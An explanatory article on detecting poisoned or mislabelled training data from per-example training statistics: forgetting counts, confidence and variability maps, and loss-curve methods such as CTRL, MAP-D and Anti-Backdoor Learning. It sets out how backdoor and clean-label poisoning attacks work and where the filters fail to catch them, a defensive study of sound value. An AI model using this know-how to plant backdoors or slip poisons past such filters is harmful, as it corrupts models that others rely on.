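# Forgetting Events, Dataset Maps and Loss Curves for Detecting Poisoned Training Data

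## What do training statistics record about a single example?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Some defences look for the poisoned examples during training. The model processes each example many times, and each time, whoever runs the training can record whether the model classifies the example correctly and how much probability it assigns to the label. These records may differ between poisoned and clean examples. Researchers first used such records to study how neural networks learn and to find mislabelled data, and only later to detect poisoning.

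### Training, loss and the given label

The basic setting is classification. A training set holds pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as an image or a sentence and $y_i$ is a label from a fixed list of classes. For each input, a neural network produces a probability for every class. Training proceeds in epochs, each a full pass over the dataset. Within an epoch the training program takes the examples in small batches, computes a loss for each, and shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which at epoch $e$ is

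$$\ell_i^{(e)} = -\ln p_e(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The label $y_i$ is the one given in the dataset, and it may be wrong. Every statistic below uses this label as the correct answer. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the model counts as correct when it predicts "dog".

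### What an attacker puts into the data

The simplest way to poison training data is to flip a label, for example by labeling an unaltered photograph of a frog "truck". According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), an attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model, but may need to poison a large percentage of the data this way to ruin the model's overall accuracy.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch or a rare word. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started this line of work with *BadNets* (2017). They pasted a yellow square the size of a sticky note onto images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0%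 for an unpoisoned network. These images are dirty-label poisons, meaning that their labels are false and a person who looked at them would notice.

A clean-label poison has a label that matches its content. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used pictures of birds labelled "bird", with a trigger added in the corner. Adding the trigger alone hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the attack success rate (the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output) passed 50% for only one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. When they slightly distorted the pictures before adding the trigger, enough to confuse a classifier but not a person, 75 poisoned images raised the rate above 50% for half of the classes. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Checkerboard*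 (2026) computes its trigger from a formula, without training a model or consulting the data, and outperforms earlier clean-label attacks that keep their changes to the image within a fixed bound.

Most backdoors in the literature are universal, meaning the trigger works on any input. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also deals with partial backdoors, which work only on inputs from a source class the attacker chooses. A partial version of the traffic-sign attack would make the model classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, without changing how it classifies warning signs with the same square. An attacker can teach the model this exception by adding some training images of warning signs that have the square and keep their true label.

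Targeted clean-label poisons involve no trigger at all. The attacker wants one particular test input, say a certain photograph of a frog, to come out as "truck". In the method that Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call feature collision, the attacker starts from a real truck picture $x_b$ and looks for a poisoned picture $x_p$ that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b\rVert^2 .$$

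Here $x_t$ is the frog photograph, and $f$ is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of internal features. The first term makes the poison's features similar to the frog's, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the poison looking like the original truck. A model trained on enough such pictures learns to assign that region of its feature space, including the frog, to trucks.

### The statistics and their formulas

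Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced the forgetting event. Let $a_i^{(e)}$ be 1 if the class with the highest probability at check $e$ is the given label, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a fall from 1 to 0 between two successive checks, and a learning event is a rise from 0 to 1. Over $E$ checks the number of forgetting events is

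$$F_i = \sum_{e=1}^{E-1} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a_i^{(e)} = 1 \text{ and } a_i^{(e+1)} = 0\right].$$

Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a batch, just before the update, because checking every example after every update would take far too much computation. A model may forget an example and relearn it between two checks, so the count of forgetting events is a lower bound.

Examples that the model never gets right have no forgetting events, so a simple count would group them with the easiest examples in the dataset. When Toneva and colleagues sort examples, they treat the never-learned ones as forgotten infinitely often. They call an example "unforgettable" only if the model learns it at some point and never forgets it afterwards. Their published counting procedure returns zero for both never-learned and unforgettable examples, so anyone who reuses it has to add the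 rule for never-learned examples separately.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, work with the probability instead of the right-or-wrong verdict. Confidence is its mean over epochs, and variability is its standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\bigr)^2}.$$

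They add a coarser measure, correctness, which is the fraction of epochs in which the model gives the given label:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} a_i^{(e)}.$$

A dataset map plots every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Swayamdipta and colleagues name three regions: easy-to-learn at the top left, hard-to-learn at the bottom left, and ambiguous on the right. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an example with confidence $\hat\mu_i$ has variability of at most $\sqrt{\hat\mu_i(1-\hat\mu_i)}$, so examples with confidence near 0 or 1 must lie close to the left edge.

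The loss curve involves no summary. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, write it as a vector with one entry per epoch:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = \left(\ell_i^{(1)}, \ell_i^{(2)}, \ldots, \ell_i^{(E)}\right).$$

Two examples are then two points in $E$-dimensional space, and a defender can measure the distance between them or sort them into clusters.

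All of these numbers depend on the training run as well as the example. They are fairly stable when only the random starting point changes. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of different runs, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 or higher for confidence and variability on a dataset of commonsense reasoning questions. Changing the architecture affects the numbers more and can move an example from one region of the map to another.

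### Four examples over six epochs

The table below is for a model that trains for six epochs on a task with two classes. With two classes, the model is correct when the given label has a probability above 0.5. The clean example begins at exactly 0.5, which the table counts as incorrect.

| Example | Probability of the given label | Loss curve | Forgetting events | Correctness | Confidence | Variability |
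|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.69, 0.36, 0.22, 0.11, 0.11, 0.05 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous | 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.36, 0.92, 0.22, 0.80, 0.11 | 2 | 3/6 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Mislabelled | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 | 2.30, 2.30, 1.61, 1.20, 0.80, 0.51 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Strongly triggered | 0.6, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 6/6 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

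For the ambiguous example, the six probabilities add up to 3.65, so their mean, the confidence, is 0.61. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.242. Dividing by six and taking the square root gives a variability of 0.20. The model's predictions alternate between wrong and right, starting with wrong, so forgetting events occur at the third and fifth epochs.

The forgetting count is zero for three of the four examples, although their histories have little in common. The count doesn't record how wrong the model was, or for how long. Even the mislabelled example counts as unforgettable, because the model learns it in the last epoch and training ends before the model can forget it. Had training stopped one epoch earlier, the model would never have learned it, and it would rank as forgotten infinitely often, at the opposite end of the ranking. This is mostly a risk in short runs. When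 Toneva and colleagues changed a fifth of CIFAR-10's labels at random and trained for much longer, no mislabelled example ended up unforgettable.

The mislabelled example is easy to identify by its confidence of 0.29. But neither confidence nor variability records the order of events. Reversing the example's sequence, so that the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, leaves both numbers unchanged, even though the model now starts out right and ends up badly wrong. The forgetting count does change, from zero to one. Correctness doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

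Variability barely differs among these four examples, ranging from 0.14 to 0.20. More than four fifths of the triggered example's variance comes from the first epoch, before the model has learned the trigger. On a dataset map, the triggered example would sit above and slightly to the left of the ordinary clean one, where a very easy clean example would also sit.

The loss curve keeps all six values in order, so one can recover the probabilities from it and recompute confidence and variability. It leaves out how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. This makes no difference with two classes, but with ten, a probability of 0.3 may or may not be the highest, so one cannot always tell from the loss curve alone whether a forgetting event took place. The logarithm also stretches differences at low probabilities and squeezes them near 1. In straight-line distance from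 the ordinary clean curve, the mislabelled curve lies 3.19 away, the ambiguous one 1.01 and the triggered one 0.46. A filter that flagged the curves farthest from that clean curve first would reach the poisoned example last, after the harmless ambiguous one.

None of these statistics record why an example is hard or easy for a model. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, a 2022 paper on forgetting, criticizes existing measures for giving similar scores to examples that are hard because they are rare, complex or mislabeled. A defender who uses such measures to look for poison has the same trouble telling these causes apart.

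### Why a poison might leave a mark

To lower its loss on a training example, a model has to learn a connection between the content and the label. For clean examples, this connection usually comes from patterns shared with many other examples. A poisoned example has a feature or a label that the rest of the data does not support. If its label was flipped, the model has to memorise the individual image. If it contains a backdoor trigger, the model can connect the trigger with the label. Because every poisoned example carries the trigger, the model can learn this connection once and use it for all of them.

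The size of an example's gradient helps to explain when a model will use the trigger. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the model's raw score for the example's given label is proportional in size to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the current probability of that label. For a bird picture with $p = 0.95$, $1 - p$ is only 0.05, so the picture changes the model little, and little of that change goes into learning the patch in the corner. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit starts with a low $p$, so its gradient stays large until the model learns to use the yellow square. This fits the failure of the plain clean-label attack in 2019, and its success once the pictures were hard to recognise. It also fits the condition in *Checkerboard* that a model will learn a clean-label trigger against the ordinary content of the class only if the trigger shifts the model's internal features distinctively and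 consistently.

Turner and colleagues poisoned 300 automobile images and tracked their losses during training, both with and without the trigger. The poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, and often much smaller, when the trigger was present, but their losses stayed high throughout training when it was absent. The model was therefore fitting them almost entirely through the trigger. A defender's log covers only the images as they appear in the dataset, with the trigger, so a well-learned poison can look like an easy example.

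It is less clear how reliable this mark is. Alex and colleagues argue that unnatural features and false labels give backdoored examples unusual training dynamics, which may be faster or slower than those of clean data depending on the attack. Gao and colleagues expect the loss curves to differ because they describe the model as learning two tasks at once, a main task from the clean examples and a backdoor task from the poisoned ones. But they also found that the raw curves overlap so much that separating them directly is almost impossible. NIST cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. For example, if nearly every ship in a dataset floats on blue water, a model may learn the water as a shortcut to the label "ship", much as it would learn a trigger. Targeted clean-label poisons are arguably the hardest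 to detect this way, since they have neither a false label nor a repeated trigger.

### Who keeps the record, and how to score a filter

Only someone who controls the training can collect these statistics. Alex and colleagues assume a defender who chooses the model and all its settings but takes the labelled data from an unchecked outside source. The attacker controls part of that data and nothing else. Gao and colleagues have in mind a data curator, a company that buys examples from many contributors and resells the collection. The curator would train a model only to clean the data once before the sale. Someone who downloads a finished model has no record to inspect, and neither does a customer who outsources the training to the attacker, the situation Gu and colleagues originally worried about.

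The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate (the share of the training set that is poisoned), and the data may contain no poison. Some methods give the defender a small set of examples known to be clean. Alex and colleagues provide 250, while Gao and colleagues provide none.

A filter turns one or more of the statistics into a score and flags the examples on the suspicious side of a threshold. Three measures describe how well it does:

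$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{poisoned examples flagged}}{\text{all poisoned examples}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{clean examples flagged}}{\text{all clean examples}},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{poisoned examples flagged}}{\text{all examples flagged}}.$$

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested a crude filter. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of each of 50,000 images, 100 of which were dirty-label poisons. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, which gives a detection rate of about 20%, a false positive rate of about 0.6% (280 of 49,900 clean images) and a precision of about 7%. In 2025, Gao and colleagues used loss curves from training on the poisoned data itself and reported detection rates above 95% at a false positive rate no higher than about 0.6%, though in different tests.

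Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. For a poisoning rate $\pi$, a detection rate $D$ and a false positive rate $F$, it equals

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one example in a hundred is poisoned, 49% of the examples it flags are poisoned. This share, the filter's precision, drops to 9% if one in a thousand is poisoned.

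A high detection rate does not guarantee safety either, because very few poisoned examples can install a backdoor. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original patch attack on CIFAR-10, around 75 poisoned images were enough. A filter that caught 90% of 750 such images would still leave 75. Alex and colleagues therefore retrain the model on the data that remains after filtering and measure the attack success rate again.

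## How well do they find mislabelled examples?

Random label flipping, the simplest poisoning attack, looks just like careless human annotation, so research on labelling mistakes (label noise) also applies to it. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates poisoning attacks from noise processes, but an attacker can imitate noise.

It is a weak attack. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker flips each label with probability $\eta$. A classifier whose true error rate is $r$ will then disagree with the corrupted labels at a rate of

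$$r(1-\eta) + (1-r)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,r .$$

With a fifth of the labels flipped, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with 15% true error disagrees with 29%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error as long as the attacker flips fewer than half of the labels. Diochnos says this is why minimising training error still works under random noise.

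### Why networks fit wrong labels late

Yue and Jha (2022), in *CTRL*, analyse a toy problem to show why a network fits correct labels first. The inputs of the two classes, +1 and −1, lie in tight clouds around opposite points, $v$ and $-v$, at distance 1 from the origin. A share $\Delta$ of the labels is wrong. The model has a single parameter vector $\theta$, which starts at zero, and gives input $x$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta^T x})$ of belonging to class +1.

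In the first training step, each correctly labelled example pushes $\theta$ towards $v$, and each mislabelled one pushes it towards $-v$. The average push along $v$ is $\tfrac12(1-2\Delta)$, so wrong labels weaken it but cannot reverse it while they are in the minority.

Let $m = \theta^T v$ be the distance that $\theta$ has moved in the right direction. An example at the centre of its cloud has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ if its label is correct and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ if it is wrong, a difference of $m$. With 20% wrong labels and a learning rate of 1, the first step gives $m = 0.3$. Every example starts with a loss of 0.69. After one step, the loss is 0.55 for the correctly labelled example and 0.85 for the mislabelled one, so learning from the majority has raised the loss on the wrong label.

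The gap doesn't last. As the model becomes confident on the correctly labelled examples, their gradients shrink, and the mislabelled examples account for more and more of each update. A large network then memorises them one by one. Yue and Jha observed this on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, after corrupting 17% of the labels. The average loss of the mislabelled images stayed roughly level for a long time, then fell until the network had learned every image. A defender who examined only the finished network would have missed most of the signal.

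*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) also finds two stages of learning in a two-layer convolutional network. Its analysis covers only random label errors, and the paper lists structured and adversarial errors as future work.

### What forgetting counts and confidence pick up

Toneva and colleagues changed a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and found that the most forgotten images were mislabelled ones. To check that these images were not simply difficult, they trained on the same images with their original labels and found far less forgetting. They published the distributions of the counts but did not choose a cut-off, so the experiment gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

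Another of their experiments suggests that a high forgetting count can mean an unreadable picture rather than a wrong label. When they left the labels unchanged but added heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting events resembled the one for wrong labels. In the unaltered dataset, the most forgotten images were merely unusual, such as a truck against a brown background.

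Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a similar test on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers each. They flipped 1% of the labels, choosing only examples from the easy-to-learn region to avoid ones that were already wrong. After retraining RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, they fitted a simple linear classifier to tell flipped examples from untouched ones by confidence alone. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, was 100%. With variability instead of confidence, the score was only 70%.

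This was a favourable test because the model had found the flipped examples easy before their labels were changed, so its confidence in their labels could fall sharply, and because the test set contained as many flipped examples as clean ones.

The same classifier performed worse on the original datasets. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first. Two of the researchers then relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%.

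A flagged example was thus much more likely to be bad, but the classifier missed most of the bad examples. If 13% holds for all of WinoGrande, it found about 21 bad examples and missed about 5,200. In SNLI it found roughly 11,400 and missed 19,400, a detection rate of 37%. These figures are rough because the samples were small and "bad" here includes sentences that are only ambiguous, but both detection rates are far below 100%.

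### Correct examples that are hard to learn

The hard-to-learn region at the bottom left of a dataset map contains mislabelled examples, but also examples with no clear right answer. In one hard-to-learn WinoGrande sentence, Jason is in a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly. The dataset gives the answer as Joel, which is plainly wrong. In another, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, because one of them has to be at work at 10 am, and either name could be right. Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that human annotators had often disagreed about the SNLI examples in which the model had low confidence.

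Many of the hard-to-learn examples are useful, so a defender who deleted them all would lose good training data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande, it scored 77.9% on validation questions, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full dataset.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, compared two pictures of harmless moles, one labelled correctly and the other labelled as melanoma. For each, they tracked the entropy of the model's prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The two curves were nearly indistinguishable. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) similarly warns that ambiguous but correctly labelled examples can score as high as mislabelled ones on EL2N,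 a popular difficulty score.

To fix this, Li and colleagues give the entropy a sign, positive in epochs when the model predicts the given label and negative when it predicts something else, and add up the values over all epochs. When an image is hard but correctly labelled, the model tends to disagree with the label early on and agree later, so the negative and positive values partly cancel. When an image is mislabelled, the model usually keeps disagreeing. On a skin-lesion dataset with 10% wrong labels, adding the sign raised F1 from 35% to 48%, which is a clear improvement but still a poor score.

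### CTRL: clustering the loss curves

Yue and Jha's method, CTRL, uses the whole loss curve and needs no examples with known labels. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on the corrupted data and store the loss of every example at every epoch. This gives a matrix with one row per example and one column per epoch. For CIFAR-10 it has 50,000 rows and 200 columns.
2. Cap every loss at $2\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. A network that guesses evenly has a loss of $\ln C$, so the cap is twice that, or about 4.6 for ten classes. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the comparison.
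3. Smooth each row with a moving average over five epochs, because single loss curves jump around a lot.
4. Divide the epochs into one, two or four windows of equal length.
5. In each window, take the examples of one given label at a time and sort their curves into two or three clusters. CTRL uses K-means, which assigns each curve to the cluster whose average curve is nearest.
6. Mark the cluster with the highest total loss as mislabelled. With three clusters, CTRL may mark the top two.
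7. Keep an example if enough windows mark it as clean.

Step 5 treats each class separately because some classes have higher losses than others, and correct examples of a difficult class could otherwise be mistaken for mislabelled ones. The published pseudocode for step 7 mistakenly requires more votes than the threshold, so with one window and a threshold of one it would reject everything. The paper's worked example accepts a number of votes equal to the threshold.

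The choices in steps 4 to 7 allow 18 combinations. CTRL tries them all and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{silhouette} \times \left(\text{training accuracy on kept examples} \times \frac{\text{mean loss of flagged examples}}{\text{mean loss of kept examples}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The silhouette score measures how much closer the curves are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Yue and Jha set the exponent $\alpha$ by hand for each dataset, and the choice can greatly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 22% wrong labels, CTRL classified 94.8% of the labels correctly as clean or wrong with $\alpha = 0.25$, but only 85.2% with $\alpha = 1$. They suggest choosing $\alpha$ from a histogram of the losses. A defender can't check the choice directly without knowing which labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes this difficulty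 for most detectors of this kind.

CTRL did well with the settings Yue and Jha chose. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, it correctly classified 97.4% of the labels as clean or wrong. Confident learning, which relies on a model's predictions on examples held out of its training, got 92.6% right. Calling every label clean would have scored 80.1%. Yue and Jha then removed the flagged images and retrained the network, and its test accuracy rose from 80.0% to 93.0%. Training on the original CIFAR-10 labels gave 95.4%.

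These accuracy figures are less reassuring when poison is rare. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, calling every label clean would be 99% accurate but would find none of the errors. On CIFAR-10 with no flipped labels, CTRL scored 97.9%, so it flagged about 1,000 of the 50,000 images. K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even if the data contains no errors.

### MAP-D: comparing curves with known examples

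CTRL has to assume that the cluster with the higher loss contains the mislabelled examples. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption by adding "probe" examples whose category is already known. Its method, MAP-D, uses 250 probes for each category of interest, including typical images, atypical images, images with random labels and images blurred by random noise. No human has to label the probes. For example, changing the label of an ordinary image produces a mislabelled probe.

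The network trains on the probes along with the rest of the data. For each remaining example, MAP-D finds the 20 probes with the nearest loss curves, by straight-line distance. If 14 of these are mislabelled and 6 are atypical, it gives the example a 70% probability of being mislabelled and a 30% probability of being atypical. In principle, this can separate mislabelled examples from atypical ones, which both appear in the bottom left of a dataset map.

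Siddiqui and colleagues tested MAP-D on held-out probes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It assigned about 82% of the probes to the correct category when they used only the four categories that were easiest to separate. This fell to 78% when they added two more categories, images from outside the dataset and random outputs, because the loss curves overlapped. They also used MAP-D's probabilities to correct labels during training, mixing the given label with the model's own prediction. At extreme noise levels on CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached about 59% accuracy, compared with 47% for an earlier method that fits a statistical mixture to the losses.

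MAP-D can only recognise categories for which someone has made probes, and only if their curves differ. Wrong labels are easy to imitate, but a backdoor is hard to imitate without knowing the trigger. BaDLoss, Alex and colleagues' adaptation of MAP-D to poisoning, therefore uses only clean probes.

### Newer tests on medical images and human errors

Zhang, Shou and colleagues tried a shorter version of loss-curve clustering on 10,788 retinal photographs in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (July 2026). Senior eye doctors had checked each label, which recorded whether the patient had diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral. Zhang and colleagues flipped 648 labels, or 6%, half in each direction, and trained an older image network, Inception-v3, for eight epochs.

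Six numbers summarised each loss curve: its overall mean, its mean over the first four epochs, the position of its steepest drop, the mean before that drop, the mean after it, and the difference between those last two means. K-means then used these numbers to divide the images into two groups. The suspicious group contained 488 of the 648 mislabelled images and 492 of the 10,140 correct ones, which is a detection rate of 75%, a false positive rate of 4.9% and a precision of 50%.

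This is quite useful for Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was to choose images for doctors to check again. Doctors would have to review only 9% of the dataset, and correcting the errors they found would cut the error rate from 6% to 1.5%. The result is less impressive as a defence against poisoning, because a quarter of the flipped labels remain. The method missed 110 of the 324 errors in one direction, but only 50 in the other. Many of the missed images looked like the class they had wrongly been assigned to, and an attacker could deliberately choose such images. Some diseased eyes, for example, had very small lesions, and some healthy ones had water spots or reflections that resembled disease.

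Detectors have also done fairly well on natural human errors. On CIFAR-100N, which contains the mistakes human annotators made when relabelling CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues' signed entropy reached an F1 of 81%, compared with 64% for a mixture model fitted to the losses. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) introduced AUM, which averages over epochs how far the model's raw score for the given label exceeds its highest score for any other. Its precision and detection rate were consistently at least 90% when random errors were common. However, all the methods in that comparison struggled most with rare errors in datasets with many classes, and poisoned examples are usually rare.

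Other researchers have used loss curves for tasks other than classification. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) uses them to look for misplaced body markers in images of infants, and *Loss Knows Best* (2026) uses them to look for wrong or out-of-order labels in videos.

### Random and systematic errors

Most of these tests used random errors. Systematic errors are harder to detect because a model can learn the pattern behind them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes errors that are equally likely for every example, errors whose likelihood depends on the class, and errors whose likelihood also depends on the example's content.

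Class-dependent errors narrow the gap in loss between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. Suppose a fifth of the cat pictures in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels, and those pictures look no different from the other cats. A model that has learned the overall pattern, but has not yet memorised individual pictures, will give "cat" a probability of 0.8. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each of those classes gets about 0.022, and a mislabelled cat has a loss of 3.8. If all the wrong labels are "dog", then "dog" gets 0.2 and the loss is only 1.6. A correctly labelled cat has a loss of 0.22 in both cases. Once more than half of the cats are labelled "dog", the correctly labelled ones have the higher loss, and a filter that removes high-loss examples would remove them instead.

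Systematic label errors also reduce accuracy more than random ones. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compares random wrong labels with a fixed rule that moves a label to the next class in the list. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 61.65% with heavy random noise and 33.39% with the fixed rule.

The measured effect on detection was milder. Yue and Jha concentrated the errors by ruling out 60% of the possible confusions between classes. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, this lowered CTRL's accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.2%. Li and colleagues based the wrong labels on a trained classifier's typical mistakes, so similar-looking classes were swapped more often. The table gives F1 scores with 20% of the labels wrong.

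| Dataset | Signed entropy, random errors | Signed entropy, confusable classes | AUM, random errors | AUM, confusable classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 65.6% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 57.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 48.2% |
| Prostate tissue | 77.2% | 78.2% | 72.4% | 68.3% |

In both experiments, chance still decided which individual images got a wrong label. An attacker could instead relabel every cat with a red collar as "dog". The model could then learn that a red collar means "dog", and the mislabelled cats would have low losses, like any other easy example.

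### From flipped labels to triggers

A backdoor trigger is a feature that the attacker adds to the poisoned examples, and sharing it makes them easy to fit. Examples with randomly flipped labels have no such feature in common.

The recording and clustering steps can be reused unchanged for backdoors. Working class by class may help, since all the poisoned examples in the usual attack carry the same target label. But CTRL's rule of discarding the cluster with the highest loss would keep the poisoned examples of a well-learned backdoor and discard difficult clean images. Discarding examples with low confidence or frequent forgetting would have the same problem. Clean-label poisons differ even more from label noise because their labels are correct.

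## Does a model learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones?

A model often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, especially when the trigger is strong and many training images carry it. In 2021 this looked like a general property of backdoors, but later experiments showed that with some attacks the model learns poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones, or slowly at first and then faster.

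### Nine attacks with fast-falling losses

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time and trained a small image network on each poisoned dataset. They knew which images were poisoned, so they could plot the average loss of poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell faster in the first few epochs, and for six of them it was almost zero after two.

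The attacks used very different triggers, including small patches, faint images blended over the whole picture, and patterns generated separately for each image. The three slower ones were a clean-label attack that overlays faint stripes and two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features. One of those two, feature collision, had the lowest success rate of the nine attacks, at 88.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that a model learns stronger attacks faster. But success rate only roughly predicts speed, because the other two slow attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

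Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily stop a model from learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Attackers want to poison only a few images, so they need a trigger that is easy to learn. With a harder one, the attack would fail or need many more images. But this argument only requires the model to learn the trigger by the end of training, not before everything else.

The high poisoning rate of 10% probably helped the poisoned loss fall quickly, as did running the attacks without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images.

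### How Anti-Backdoor Learning uses low losses

Li and colleagues thought it wouldn't work to stop training after about five epochs and discard the images with the lowest loss. Some poisoned images can have high losses even when their average loss is low, and the strongest attacks still work with only 50 or 100 of them. Training for longer before filtering doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too.

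In one experiment, 10% of the training images carried a patch trigger. Among the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, only 26% were poisoned (130 of 500). A random sample of 500 would have contained about 50 poisoned images. The share was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, but 89% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), widens the gap with what they call local gradient ascent. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces each example's loss $\ell_i$ with

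$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\cdot \ell_i ,$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, which means that the given label has a probability above 0.61, the sign flips and the next update pushes the loss back up. This keeps the clean losses from settling near zero. The push applies to poisoned examples as well, so the method depends on the model learning the trigger fast enough to carry them well below the threshold anyway.

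The model learned examples poisoned with the patch trigger faster than clean ones. With local gradient ascent, all the isolated images in all three datasets were poisoned. A higher threshold further widened the gap between poisoned and clean examples but made training less stable.

On CIFAR-10 this gives a precision of 100% but a detection rate of only 10%, since 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remain. When Li and colleagues removed the 500 isolated images and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded every time. ABL therefore keeps the isolated images and uses them to remove the backdoor. It trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 more epochs, then spends 20 epochs raising the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest. Because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, unlearning the link between the two on 500 images weakens it for all of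 them. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 3% for the patch trigger, and from 98% to 8% on average over ten attacks.

ABL thus needs only the very lowest losses to belong to poisoned images, but even this condition can fail. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, tested ABL against the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. If these rates refer to the full dataset, the 10% case is unusual because it poisons all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the target class.

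ABL can also miss attacks when a dataset contains several. Alex and colleagues point out that examples from the attack with the lowest losses may fill the isolated set, leaving no room for examples from the others.

### Attacks that a model learns slowly

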